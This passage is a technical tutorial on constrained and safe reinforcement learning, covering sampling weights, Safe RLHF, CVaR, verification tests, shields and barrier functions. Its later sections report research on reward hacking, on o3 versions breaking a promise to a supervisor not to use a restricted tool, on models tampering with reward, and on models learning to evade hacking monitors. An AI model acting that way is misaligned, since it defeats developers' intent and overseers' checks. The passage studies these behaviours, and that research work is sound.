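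The filter fails here because it removes unlucky deliveries instead of risky choices. In most DSRL tasks, cost can build up over hundreds of steps, so a trajectory's total cost is a much better measure of how the agent behaved. Filtering should therefore work best for frequent, small costs and worst for rare disasters. It also depends on accurate records. To test this, Liu and colleagues provide a tool that relabels some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, and a filter that relies on those labels would keep them.

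Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, describe the same gap for agents that never visit unsafe states. Such an agent has no evidence in its data that an untried action is worse than a familiar one. They therefore penalise the agent for departing from a policy known to be safe. They note that a policy imitated from safe data isn't strictly safe, because it may reach states that the data don't cover.

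*OSIL* (2026) instead keeps the dangerous examples. It uses a small set of trajectories with high return and high cost to show what not to do, alongside a larger unlabelled set. Haroon and Fleming explain that it learns a cost for each step by contrasting the two sets, then uses that cost to penalise the imitating policy.

### Choosing the sampling weights

The right weights depend on what the resampled data are for. If the aim is a more cautious agent, the designer should change the penalty or the limit, where an auditor can see it. If the aim is a better estimate of harm, the following procedure keeps the estimate honest:

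1. Set aside a stream of episodes that nobody resamples, as Greenberg and colleagues do with a fifth of each batch, and measure the natural rate of harm on it.
2. Raise the share of harmful samples until each batch contains a few dozen. With a crash rate of 0.01 and batches of 256, a share of 10% gives about 26.
3. Weight each sample by its natural probability divided by its sampled probability. In this example, the weights are 0.1 for crashes and 1.1 for everything else.
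4. When training on a worst fraction, start with all episodes and tighten gradually. Leave time at the end for training at the final value.
5. Train a second agent with uniform sampling and the same constraint, and compare the two on new episodes.

The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is a useful check on the weights. It estimates how many unweighted samples would give the same precision for an ordinary average. For a batch of 256, it is about 235 when crashes make up a tenth of the batch and 131 when they make up half. A very low number means a few samples dominate the update. If many weights are capped, the correction is incomplete.

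The critic's predictions also need checking against the untouched episodes. If the critic predicts a 5% chance of crashing on the detour and only 1% of those episodes crash, the weights are missing or wrong. With correct weights, changing the share of harmful samples should affect how fast the agent learns but not the policy it finally learns. If the final crash rate changes by more than it usually varies between seeds, the sampling is probably acting as a hidden penalty.

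A designer can find some faults by inspecting the batches. If the buffer holds three crashes and each batch contains 26, each crash appears about nine times per batch, and the network may memorise it. The designer then needs more crashes, real or simulated, because raising the share of crashes in each batch would only repeat the same three more often. If every episode in the worst fraction has the same return, the agent has stopped learning from them, and the fraction should be larger.

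For a fixed dataset, the designer can compare how often each risky action appears before and after filtering. In the delivery data, the shortcut's share fell only from 50% to 47.6%, because the filter removed the trips that happened to crash but kept most of the trips that took the shortcut. The designer could have identified the shortcut as the problem by estimating each route's crash rate from the unfiltered data.

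## Constraints and data selection in language model training

Developers of large language models also have to choose between changing the reward, imposing a limit and selecting the data. After a model has learned to predict text, they usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

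In the terms used so far, the prompt $x$ is the state, the response $y$ is the action, and the language model is the policy $\pi(y|x)$. A single exchange lasts one step, like a delivery, so discounting has no effect. The main difference is that the reward $r(x,y)$ and the cost $c(x,y)$ both come from networks trained on human judgments, with no sensor to detect a crash. Either network can be wrong.

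Developers also penalise the model for drifting away from the version they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a 2026 paper, writes the constrained problem as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. For a given penalty weight $\lambda$, the best policy has a known form:

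$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}$$

The probabilities change smoothly with $\lambda$, and each $\lambda$ has only one best policy. The delivery robot's jumps between routes therefore disappear, as they did under entropy regularisation.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, and an annotator who can give only one ranking has to decide which matters more. Annotators also labelled each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness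 and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The cost model $C$ learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w)-C(y_l))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w C(y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l C(y_l))\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of a pair, $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term trains the model to give the more harmful response the higher cost. It depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave it unchanged. With this term alone, a cost limit of zero would therefore be arbitrary. The second term makes zero a meaningful limit by pushing the costs of harmful responses above it and those of harmless responses below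 it.

Dai and colleagues first required every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Because they considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead, requiring $\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$, where $d$ is a margin the designer picks. A Lagrange multiplier rises and falls with a moving average of the cost.

Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. According to human annotators, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness improved. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also added new human labels and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, the researchers also added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the model. The test set was built largely around the 14 harm categories, so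 these rates aren't estimates for ordinary use.

A closer test compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4. This is a little surprising because, when the objective includes the drift penalty, the constrained optimum is also the only optimum for one particular fixed weight. The multiplier's advantage must therefore come from the path training took, from the lack of a good weight among the seven, or from noise in training and judging.

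### When the average hides a class of prompts

A limit on average cost is weaker here than in the warehouse, because the costs can be negative. Suppose a fifth of a model's responses are clearly harmful, with a cost of 10, and the rest have a cost of −3. The average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. The model could also meet the limit by making its harmless answers blander, since lowering their cost offsets the cost of harmful ones. Setting $C$ to 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one removes this problem, and the average becomes the rate of harmful responses, which an operator can understand.

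Even a limit on the rate can conceal a dangerous class of prompts. Suppose 5% of the prompts ask about medication and the rest are everyday requests. Everyday answers are harmful 0.5% of the time. For medication prompts, the model can give a detailed answer, worth 9 points of reward and harmful 30% of the time, or a cautious one, worth 5 points and harmful 1% of the time. The operator allows harm in 2% of responses. If the model always gives the detailed answer, the overall rate is

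$$0.95 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.01975$$

which is within the limit. The multiplier falls to zero, and nothing discourages the detailed answers, although they break the limit fifteenfold on the prompts where it matters most.

The same limit allows more or less harm depending on the mix of training prompts. The table shows the best policy within the limit, ignoring the drift penalty.

| Share of medication prompts in training | Detailed answers to medication prompts | Harmful answers to medication prompts |
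|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 30% |
| 10% | 50% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 3.5% |
| Any share, with a separate 2% limit for each class | 3.4% | 2% |

A team that adds everyday prompts to make the model more useful therefore loosens the safety constraint without changing its limit. The mix of prompts can also change after training. If medication prompts rise from 5% to 10% of the mix once the model is in use, the first policy's overall harm rate rises to 3.45%.

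A designer can apply the limit to smaller groups. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each prompt-response pair, which is safe only if $C(x,y) \le 0$. A designer can build a constraint on this definition by replacing each cost with the rectified cost $\max(C,0)$, so that very safe responses no longer offset harmful ones. In the earlier example, this raises the average cost from −0.4 to 2. But a rectified cost can't go below zero, so under a limit of zero the basic multiplier can never decrease.

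Whether a model meets a limit such as 2% on every prompt is hard to measure. If the model answers a prompt four times per update and its true harm rate on that prompt is 10%, all four answers will be harmless about two-thirds of the time. Setting a limit for each class of prompts is a workable compromise. Each class needs its own multiplier and enough prompts to estimate its rate, and someone has to define the classes, for which the 14 harm categories would be a natural start.

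### Successors to Safe RLHF

Several later methods change how training enforces the average limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for models that take images as well as text, keeps the adaptive multiplier but updates its logarithm:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The multiplier can never become negative, but it reacts slowly when it is small. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a cost that stays 1 above the limit, it takes about ten updates to go from 0.5 to 1, and roughly a thousand to go from 0.01 to 1. A long safe period early in training could therefore leave the model almost unpenalised when harmful responses return.

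*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. How well a fixed penalty works depends on what the designer applies it to. A fixed price for each unit of cost has the weaknesses described earlier. The designer can instead penalise only the amount by which the policy's average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) - K\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

This is called an exact penalty. For the delivery robot, the score rises by 2.16 per unit of $p$ up to $p = 4/9$, and then changes by $2.16 - 0.09K$ per unit. For any $K$ above 24, the 4/9 mixture is the only optimum, which no fixed reward on states and actions could achieve. The exact penalty can because it depends on the average over many deliveries, not on a single one.

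The designer still needs to know that $K$ is large enough and must estimate the average from samples. With a limit of 2% and batches of 64 responses, a model exactly at the limit will appear to exceed it in more than a third of batches. A penalty computed batch by batch would therefore push the model to be more cautious than the operator asked.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, published in 2025, points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds one that holds with high probability. For example, if a test of 1,000 new responses finds 10 harmful ones, a designer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.7%. If it finds 15, the bound is 2.3%, so the model fails a 2% limit although its measured rate is only 1.5%. This requirement accounts for sampling error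 but not for how the harm is distributed. Given enough responses, the model that gives harmful answers to 30% of medication prompts would pass, because its average rate is below 2%.

The 2026 paper on Lagrangian reward augmentation lists other successors. RAD, also from 2026, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. Under the usual definition of dominance, a model passes only if, at every cost level, its costs exceed that level no more often than a reference model's do. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

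### Training on the worst responses

Other researchers have replaced the average with CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the CVaR policy gradient to language models, using an existing reward model, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) optimises the form of CVaR that contains a threshold $z$. Both methods define the worst cases as those with the lowest reward. If the reward model scores helpfulness, useless refusals may make up the worst fraction, while a harmful answer that scores well falls outside it.

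Applying CVaR to harm helps only if the designer takes the tail over prompts rather than individual responses. Over responses, the CVaR of harm in the medication example at $\alpha = 0.05$ is $0.01975/0.05 = 0.395$, and it would be the same if the harmful responses were spread evenly over all prompts. Over prompts, the designer calculates the expected harm for each prompt and averages the worst 5%. This gives 0.30 for the model that always gives detailed medication answers and about 0.02 for one with evenly spread harm. EPOpt's stated objective works the same way with simulated robots, although it runs each robot only once. One response per prompt would not be enough to estimate that prompt's expected harm.

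Rare failures are also hard to train away because the model seldom produces them. If one response in 10,000 is unacceptable, only about one in twenty batches of 512 responses contains an example. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) presents a method that samples low-reward responses more often, so the model gets more updates on its rare failures. According to the paper, methods that learn from a fixed set of preferences may not prevent failures that the set barely covers. The new method uses the extra samples to make bad responses less likely, so it doesn't need to distort the model's estimates as biased replay does. It needs a reward model that gives bad responses low scores, and it has no setting for how often they may occur.

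### What filtering leaves in the data

A developer can also score the model's attempts at a task, delete the bad ones and train on the rest. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 experiment, tested whether a filter that makes no mistakes is enough to prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended.

The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had one wrong test case. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. When a system prompt told it to pass the tests even if this required special cases, 28% of its solutions were hacks. The experimenters sampled ten solutions per problem, chose honest ones, and then removed any remaining hacks, including two or three they caught by hand after an automated judge missed them. The final set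 had 146 solutions and no hacks.

They then trained the model on this set. When they kept the original system prompt, which encouraged hacking, hacking fell. When they removed that prompt, hacking on new problems from the same source rose well above its starting level, almost as high as after training on only hacks with the original prompt.

The filter had removed the hacks but not the reasoning that leads to them. Half of the remaining solutions included reasoning about the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Some considered a special case before deciding against it. Without the system prompt, nothing in the training data explained this focus on the tests, so the model learned to focus on them in every problem. Filtering the delivery data similarly removed the crashes but kept the shortcuts.

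A second possible explanation is that a model can pick up traits from text written by another copy of itself, even when the text looks unrelated to those traits. To test this, the experimenters trained other models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, the hacking rate ended higher than when training kept the original prompt, so this explanation can't account for the whole effect.

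The experiment covers only one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and it used supervised training on selected solutions, not a full reinforcement learning run. The experimenters did not train a model on the answers alone, which would show how much the reasoning matters. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Still, a developer who filters attempts should keep the prompts that produced them, or check the reasoning as well as the answers. However, selecting for innocent-looking reasoning could teach a model to leave its intentions out of that reasoning.

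### Models that follow the grader

In many training runs, a program or another model grades the model's attempts at thousands of different tasks. The model being trained can then learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers want.

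Their test separates the two. They make two copies of a model and train each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader rewards feature $f$ and another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. The other set reverses the preferences. The researchers then compare how often each copy's work shows the feature. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, define the difference as

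$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other authority.

The test was applied to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it then needs that tool to finish the job.

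| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Broke it when they described a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grew on average across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless features, such as the type of quotation marks, though the trend varied between evaluations. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate check, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to reward-hack raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points.

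The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project on a different model, so it is better evidence that reward-seeking depends on the training run than that the o3 result was wrong.

### Choosing the training environments

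The usual remedy for a model that has learned a narrow trick is more varied training. However, *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a mathematical toy model, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and training diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

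A simple calculation, separate from that toy model, shows why this could happen. Suppose training lasts 1,000 updates, split evenly among the environments, and each update multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in its environment by 1.01. A trick that works in only one environment gains only from that environment's updates, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards gains from all of them. Suppose also that the general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than each trick. With one environment, both grow at the same rate, so the trick stays 1,000 times more common. With four, each trick gets 250 updates and grows about 12-fold, while the general strategy grows about 21,000-fold. That brings the general strategy to about 21 times each trick's starting weight, so it overtakes each of them.

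Testing arguments like this one requires measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a formal framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait.

However, doing what the developers intend also works across environments. If every grader is accurate, it earns the same reward as following the grader, and varied environments favour both strategies equally over narrow tricks. Højmark and colleagues similarly warn that widening the training distribution may not remove reward-seeking, because training cannot penalise a strategy that scores just as well. The two strategies earn different rewards when the grader is wrong. In the simple count, following the grader gains a factor of 1.6 over following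 the developers' intentions if graders reward something unintended in 5% of updates, and a factor of 7.3 if they do so in 20%.

This suggests that grader accuracy matters more than the number of environments, so a developer should repair or remove tasks that reward cheating before adding new ones. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives another reason to fix these tasks first. It found that models trained in four kinds of game with built-in loopholes, including one where the model could tamper with its reward, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

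Developers can also add tasks that reward good conduct directly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated an OpenAI experiment of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 training steps with 32 prompts each. Rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved the model's behaviour in areas that the training hadn't covered, and on general alignment tests. The results were much weaker on other models. A reward-seeking model could also learn from such tasks only that these situations reward honesty. The o3 result therefore matters for choosing the training mix, because the late version kept its promise 91% of the time after training on documents about a grader that rewards honesty.

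### Faulty cost models and faulty enforcement

When a trained model is harmful, the enforcement method may have failed to keep the measured cost within the limit, or the cost model may have measured the wrong thing. A stronger penalty fixes only the first problem.

A Safe RLHF cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of test responses as safe or unsafe. If it erred equally often on safe and unsafe responses, and 2.45% of responses were harmful, as with the final model, it would flag about 16% of responses, and only about one in eight of those would be harmful. Dai and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on the cost model's classifications, because people did the labelling.

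Training also makes a cost model's mistakes more common. Suppose 9% of a model's responses are harmful and bluntly worded, and another 1% are harmful but presented as fiction, which the cost model always misses. Training under a perfectly enforced limit might reduce the blunt ones to 0.5% of all responses while the fictional ones grow to 6%. The measured rate of harmful responses would fall from 9% to 0.5%, but the true rate would fall only from 10% to 6.5%. Doubling the multiplier would make the fictional versions more attractive by comparison.

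Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn of this problem with monitors that detect hacking during training. If flagged attempts lose reward, the model can learn to hack in ways that the monitor misses, so a monitor that works at first may fail later. Their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters instead of penalising those attempts. The developers delete these parameters after training. GRAFT also prevented some hacks that the monitors couldn't detect, though only in tests with small models and simple monitors.

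To find out which part has failed, a developer can collect new responses, score them with the cost model and have people label the same responses independently.

| Rate according to the cost model | Rate according to people | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | Above the limit | Enforcement: the multiplier is too slow or has reached its cap, or training stopped too early |
| Within the limit | Above the limit | The cost model misses some kinds of harm |
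| Above the limit | Within the limit | The cost model flags harmless responses |
| Within the limit | Within it overall, but above it for one class of prompts | The limit covers only the average |

The human labels have to come from the final model's responses. A cost model can pass a test on responses from before training and still fail afterwards, because training can shift the language model toward the kinds of harm that the cost model misses. In the example with fictional answers, the cost model catches 90% of the harmful responses before training and about 8% afterwards.

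## Checking the trained policy and blocking unsafe actions

A training log can't prove that the final policy stays within its harm limit, so the designer freezes the policy, runs it on new episodes and records how much harm it causes. The number of episodes needed depends heavily on how safety is defined. Some requirements can't be confirmed by any number of episodes, and others apply during training, before there is a finished policy to test.

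### Counting crashes

Suppose the frozen policy completes $n$ deliveries without a crash. If its true crash probability were above $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be below $(1-p)^n$. The designer can therefore claim a crash probability of at most $p$ with 95% confidence once

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The operator's limit of 0.05 requires 59 crash-free deliveries, and a limit of 0.001 requires 2,995. At this confidence level, a policy over the limit would pass such a test at most one time in twenty.

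Safe policies often fail this test too. A robot that always takes the detour crashes in 1% of deliveries, so it has a 45% chance of at least one crash in 59. A longer test that allows up to four crashes in 181 deliveries gives the same confidence, and the detour robot passes it 96% of the time. The best policy within the limit, which crashes at a rate of exactly 0.05, fails either test about 95% of the time. A designer who has to demonstrate compliance must therefore aim for a crash rate somewhat below the limit.

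The designer also has to fix the length of the test in advance. A designer who restarts the test after every crash will eventually see 59 clean deliveries in a row, even from a robot that always takes the shortcut. Each trial also has to match the horizon in the requirement. If the operator allows a crash on 5% of days, the test needs 59 clean days rather than 59 clean deliveries, because deliveries on the same wet floor aren't independent.

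### A test for each definition

The constraint types that Wachi and colleagues collected, along with CVaR, need different tests. For each one, the table gives the fewest runs of the warehouse robot needed for 95% confidence when no run shows a problem. The robot's cost per run can be anywhere from 0 to 100.

| Requirement | What counts as a problem | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any unsafe step at most 0.05 | Any step in the walkway | 59 |
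| Total cost at most 1 in at least 99.5% of runs | A total above 1 | 598 |
| Expected cost at each step at most 0.01 | Any cost | 299 |
| Expected total cost, or expected unsafe visits, at most 1 | Any cost | 299 |
| CVaR of total cost at most 1, with α = 0.05 | Any cost | 5,990 |
| Any almost-sure limit | Any violation | No number is enough |

The number of clean runs (runs with no cost) needed to check expected total cost depends on the largest cost a run can have. If that maximum is $M$ and the average exceeds $d$, then more than a fraction $d/M$ of runs must have some cost. Ruling this out takes about $3M/d$ clean runs. With $d = 1$, raising $M$ from 100 to 10,000 increases the test from 299 runs to almost 30,000. If the largest possible cost is unknown, no sample can bound the average, because one disaster in a million runs could outweigh everything else.

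Even when some cost appears in the runs, rare large losses make the average hard to measure. The steady policy has a cost of 1 in every run, so a single run gives its exact average. The erratic policy has the same average, but estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 38,000 runs.

CVaR makes this worse because it depends only on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a disaster counts twenty times as much as it does in the plain average, so the designer has to rule out disasters that are twenty times rarer. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 1,000 test runs, the estimate averages only the worst ten runs. If the worst kind of run doesn't occur during testing, the policy looks safer than it is.

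An almost-sure limit allows no violations. A single violation disproves it, but a million runs without one are still consistent with a rate of about three violations per million. Proving that the limit holds takes an argument that covers every possible run, which requires a model of the environment.

### Testing under the right conditions

Situations have to appear in the test runs as often as they do in the environment. A replay buffer with extra crashes overstates the crash rate, and one with the crashes filtered out makes it look like zero. The buffer also contains actions from older policies, and replaying one successful delivery 59 times adds no new evidence. A designer who knows the sampling probabilities can correct for them with importance weights, but running new episodes avoids the problem.

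Even a valid test result applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a policy crashes on 2% of dry days and 20% of wet ones. If 10% of test days are wet, the crash rate is 3.8%, within the limit. If the share of wet days later rises to 40%, the crash rate becomes 9.2%, although the policy hasn't changed.

The designer can allow in advance for some change in conditions after testing. If no kind of run becomes more than $k$ times as common as it was during testing, the crash probability can rise by at most a factor of $k$. To keep it within 0.05 when $k = 4$, the designer has to show that the crash probability in testing is at most 0.0125, which takes 239 clean runs. The designer can also test wet and dry days separately, with 59 clean runs on each, and the 0.05 limit then holds for any mixture of the two. Neither method covers conditions that never came up in the test, such as ice.

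Shifts like this can be severe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, a simulated four-legged robot trained with ordinary PPO lost most of its ability to stay upright when random errors affected its actions, even infrequently.

### Harm before there is a policy to test

Changing the reward or the sampling can't keep an agent safe while it is still learning. Until a robot has crashed, the size of the crash penalty has no effect on its Q-table, and biased replay has no crashes to sample. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) that an agent that learns from penalties has to violate its constraints often enough for the penalties to spread through its value estimates.

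They tested this on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within walls. They penalised the agent for coming close to a wall, tried six margins and trained ten agents with each. At every margin, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best margin differed from task to task with no clear pattern. In the spaceship tasks, the penalty also made the agent's returns much worse.

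With an action filter, the agent doesn't have to experience the harm first, but somebody has to supply the knowledge that the filter uses.

### Shields from a formal specification

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build the filter, which they call a shield, from a written rule. Their example is a controller for a 100-litre hot water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds after each switch.

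The designer writes these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "in the next step". Software translates them into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether the requirements still hold. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the tank could do. This model requires the range of possible flows but not their probabilities.

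The software then combines the two into a game with 602 states. The controller picks an action, and an imaginary opponent picks any response that the abstraction allows. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if every response leaves the game inside this region. For example, it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow would add 6 litres and the controller couldn't close the valve in time.

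A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. If the shield replaces actions, the designer has to decide what the agent learns from a proposed action that it never carried out. Punishing the agent for the proposed action is not guaranteed to remove every unsafe action from the final policy. If the agent receives the reward that the replacement earned, it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

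The proof guarantees that the rule holds in every run, during and after training, as long as the abstraction is correct. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a burst pipe adds 5 litres per second and makes the abstraction wrong. The shield also blocks no more than it must, because each blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

The shield ignores probabilities, so it suits rules that something must never happen rather than rules that limit its probability to 0.05. Both of the delivery robot's routes can end in a crash, so a shield against crashes would keep the robot in its depot.

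A separate filter is also easier to update. *Follow the STARs* (2025) explains that designers who build a specification into the policy itself have to produce a new policy whenever the objectives or conditions change.

### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

A robot arm or a cooling system has infinitely many possible actions, so a filter can't list the safe ones. Dalal and colleagues instead add a safety layer that makes the smallest change that keeps a measured quantity within its limit. A neural network estimates how strongly each part of the action affects that quantity in the current state. If $c$ is the current value, $C$ the limit, $a$ the proposed action and $g$ the vector of estimated effects, the corrected action is

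$$a^* = a - \max\Big(0,\ \frac{g^\top a + c - C}{g^\top g}\Big)\,g$$

Suppose a data centre is at 26 °C with a limit of 27 °C, and each unit of cooling the agent cuts raises the temperature by 0.5 °C. The agent proposes to cut 4 units, which would raise the temperature to 28 °C. The fraction is $(2 + 26 - 27)/0.25 = 4$, so the layer reduces the cut by $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ units, and the temperature rises to 27 °C.

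This formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time, that the action's effect is close to linear, and that correcting a single action is enough to avoid harm. Momentum can make the last assumption false, so in the tests the layer began correcting actions while the agent was still some distance from the walls. With the layer, none of the ten agents on any of the four tasks violated a constraint during training, and in the spaceship tasks only agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

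However, these results don't guarantee safety. To train the layer, Dalal and colleagues first recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode if the object hit a wall. The count of zero violations excludes all of these episodes. The researchers also found that training data that led to more accurate predictions could produce a worse safety layer, so prediction error is a poor test of the layer. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, instead trains the layer alongside the policy, and needs a warm-up period to avoid meaningless corrections early on.

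### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns staying safe forever into a condition on each step. The designer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then requires

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ starts out positive, it can shrink but never becomes negative. For a car that must stay at least 10 metres behind another, $h$ could be the distance minus 10. At a distance of 30 metres and with $\eta = 0.1$, the gap may close by at most 2 metres in the next step. At 15 metres it may close by only 0.5.

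*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combines this filter with a learning agent. The designer supplies a rough model of the system, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates the model's errors and how uncertain those estimates are. At each step, the filter finds the smallest correction that satisfies the condition for every error within the uncertainty band. As data accumulate, the band narrows and the filter intervenes less.

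If the filter can always find such a correction, the agent stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$. When the brakes are too weak for any such correction, the filter allows a shortfall of $\epsilon$, and the guarantee weakens to $h \ge -\epsilon/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a shortfall of half a metre per step could put the car 5 metres inside the forbidden distance.

Cheng and colleagues give a band of two standard deviations as an example of 95% confidence. That confidence applies to a single prediction, so over 1,000 steps the band would fail about 50 times. A guarantee for the whole of training needs a wider band that holds for all states at once, like the one Vignola and colleagues use.

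The hardest part is finding a suitable $h$. It has to exclude states where harm hasn't happened yet but is inevitable, and computing those states becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) avoid this computation with a backup policy. They first prove that a simple controller can stay safe indefinitely in a small region, such as level flight for a drone. They then train a backup policy to reach that region quickly. During operation, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and allows only actions after which the backup policy can still reach the region safely. The backup policy needs no safety proof, because a state counts as safe only if the simulated policy reaches the region safely from there.

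The experiments compared methods on two simulated tasks, keeping a vehicle in a lane and flying a quadrotor in loops under a ceiling. In both, the target path left the safe area, so the agent had to follow it less accurately to stay safe. Each figure covers ten training seeds, with 1,000 test episodes per seed.

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
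|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Large fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Conventional barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Backup filter, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Backup filter, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

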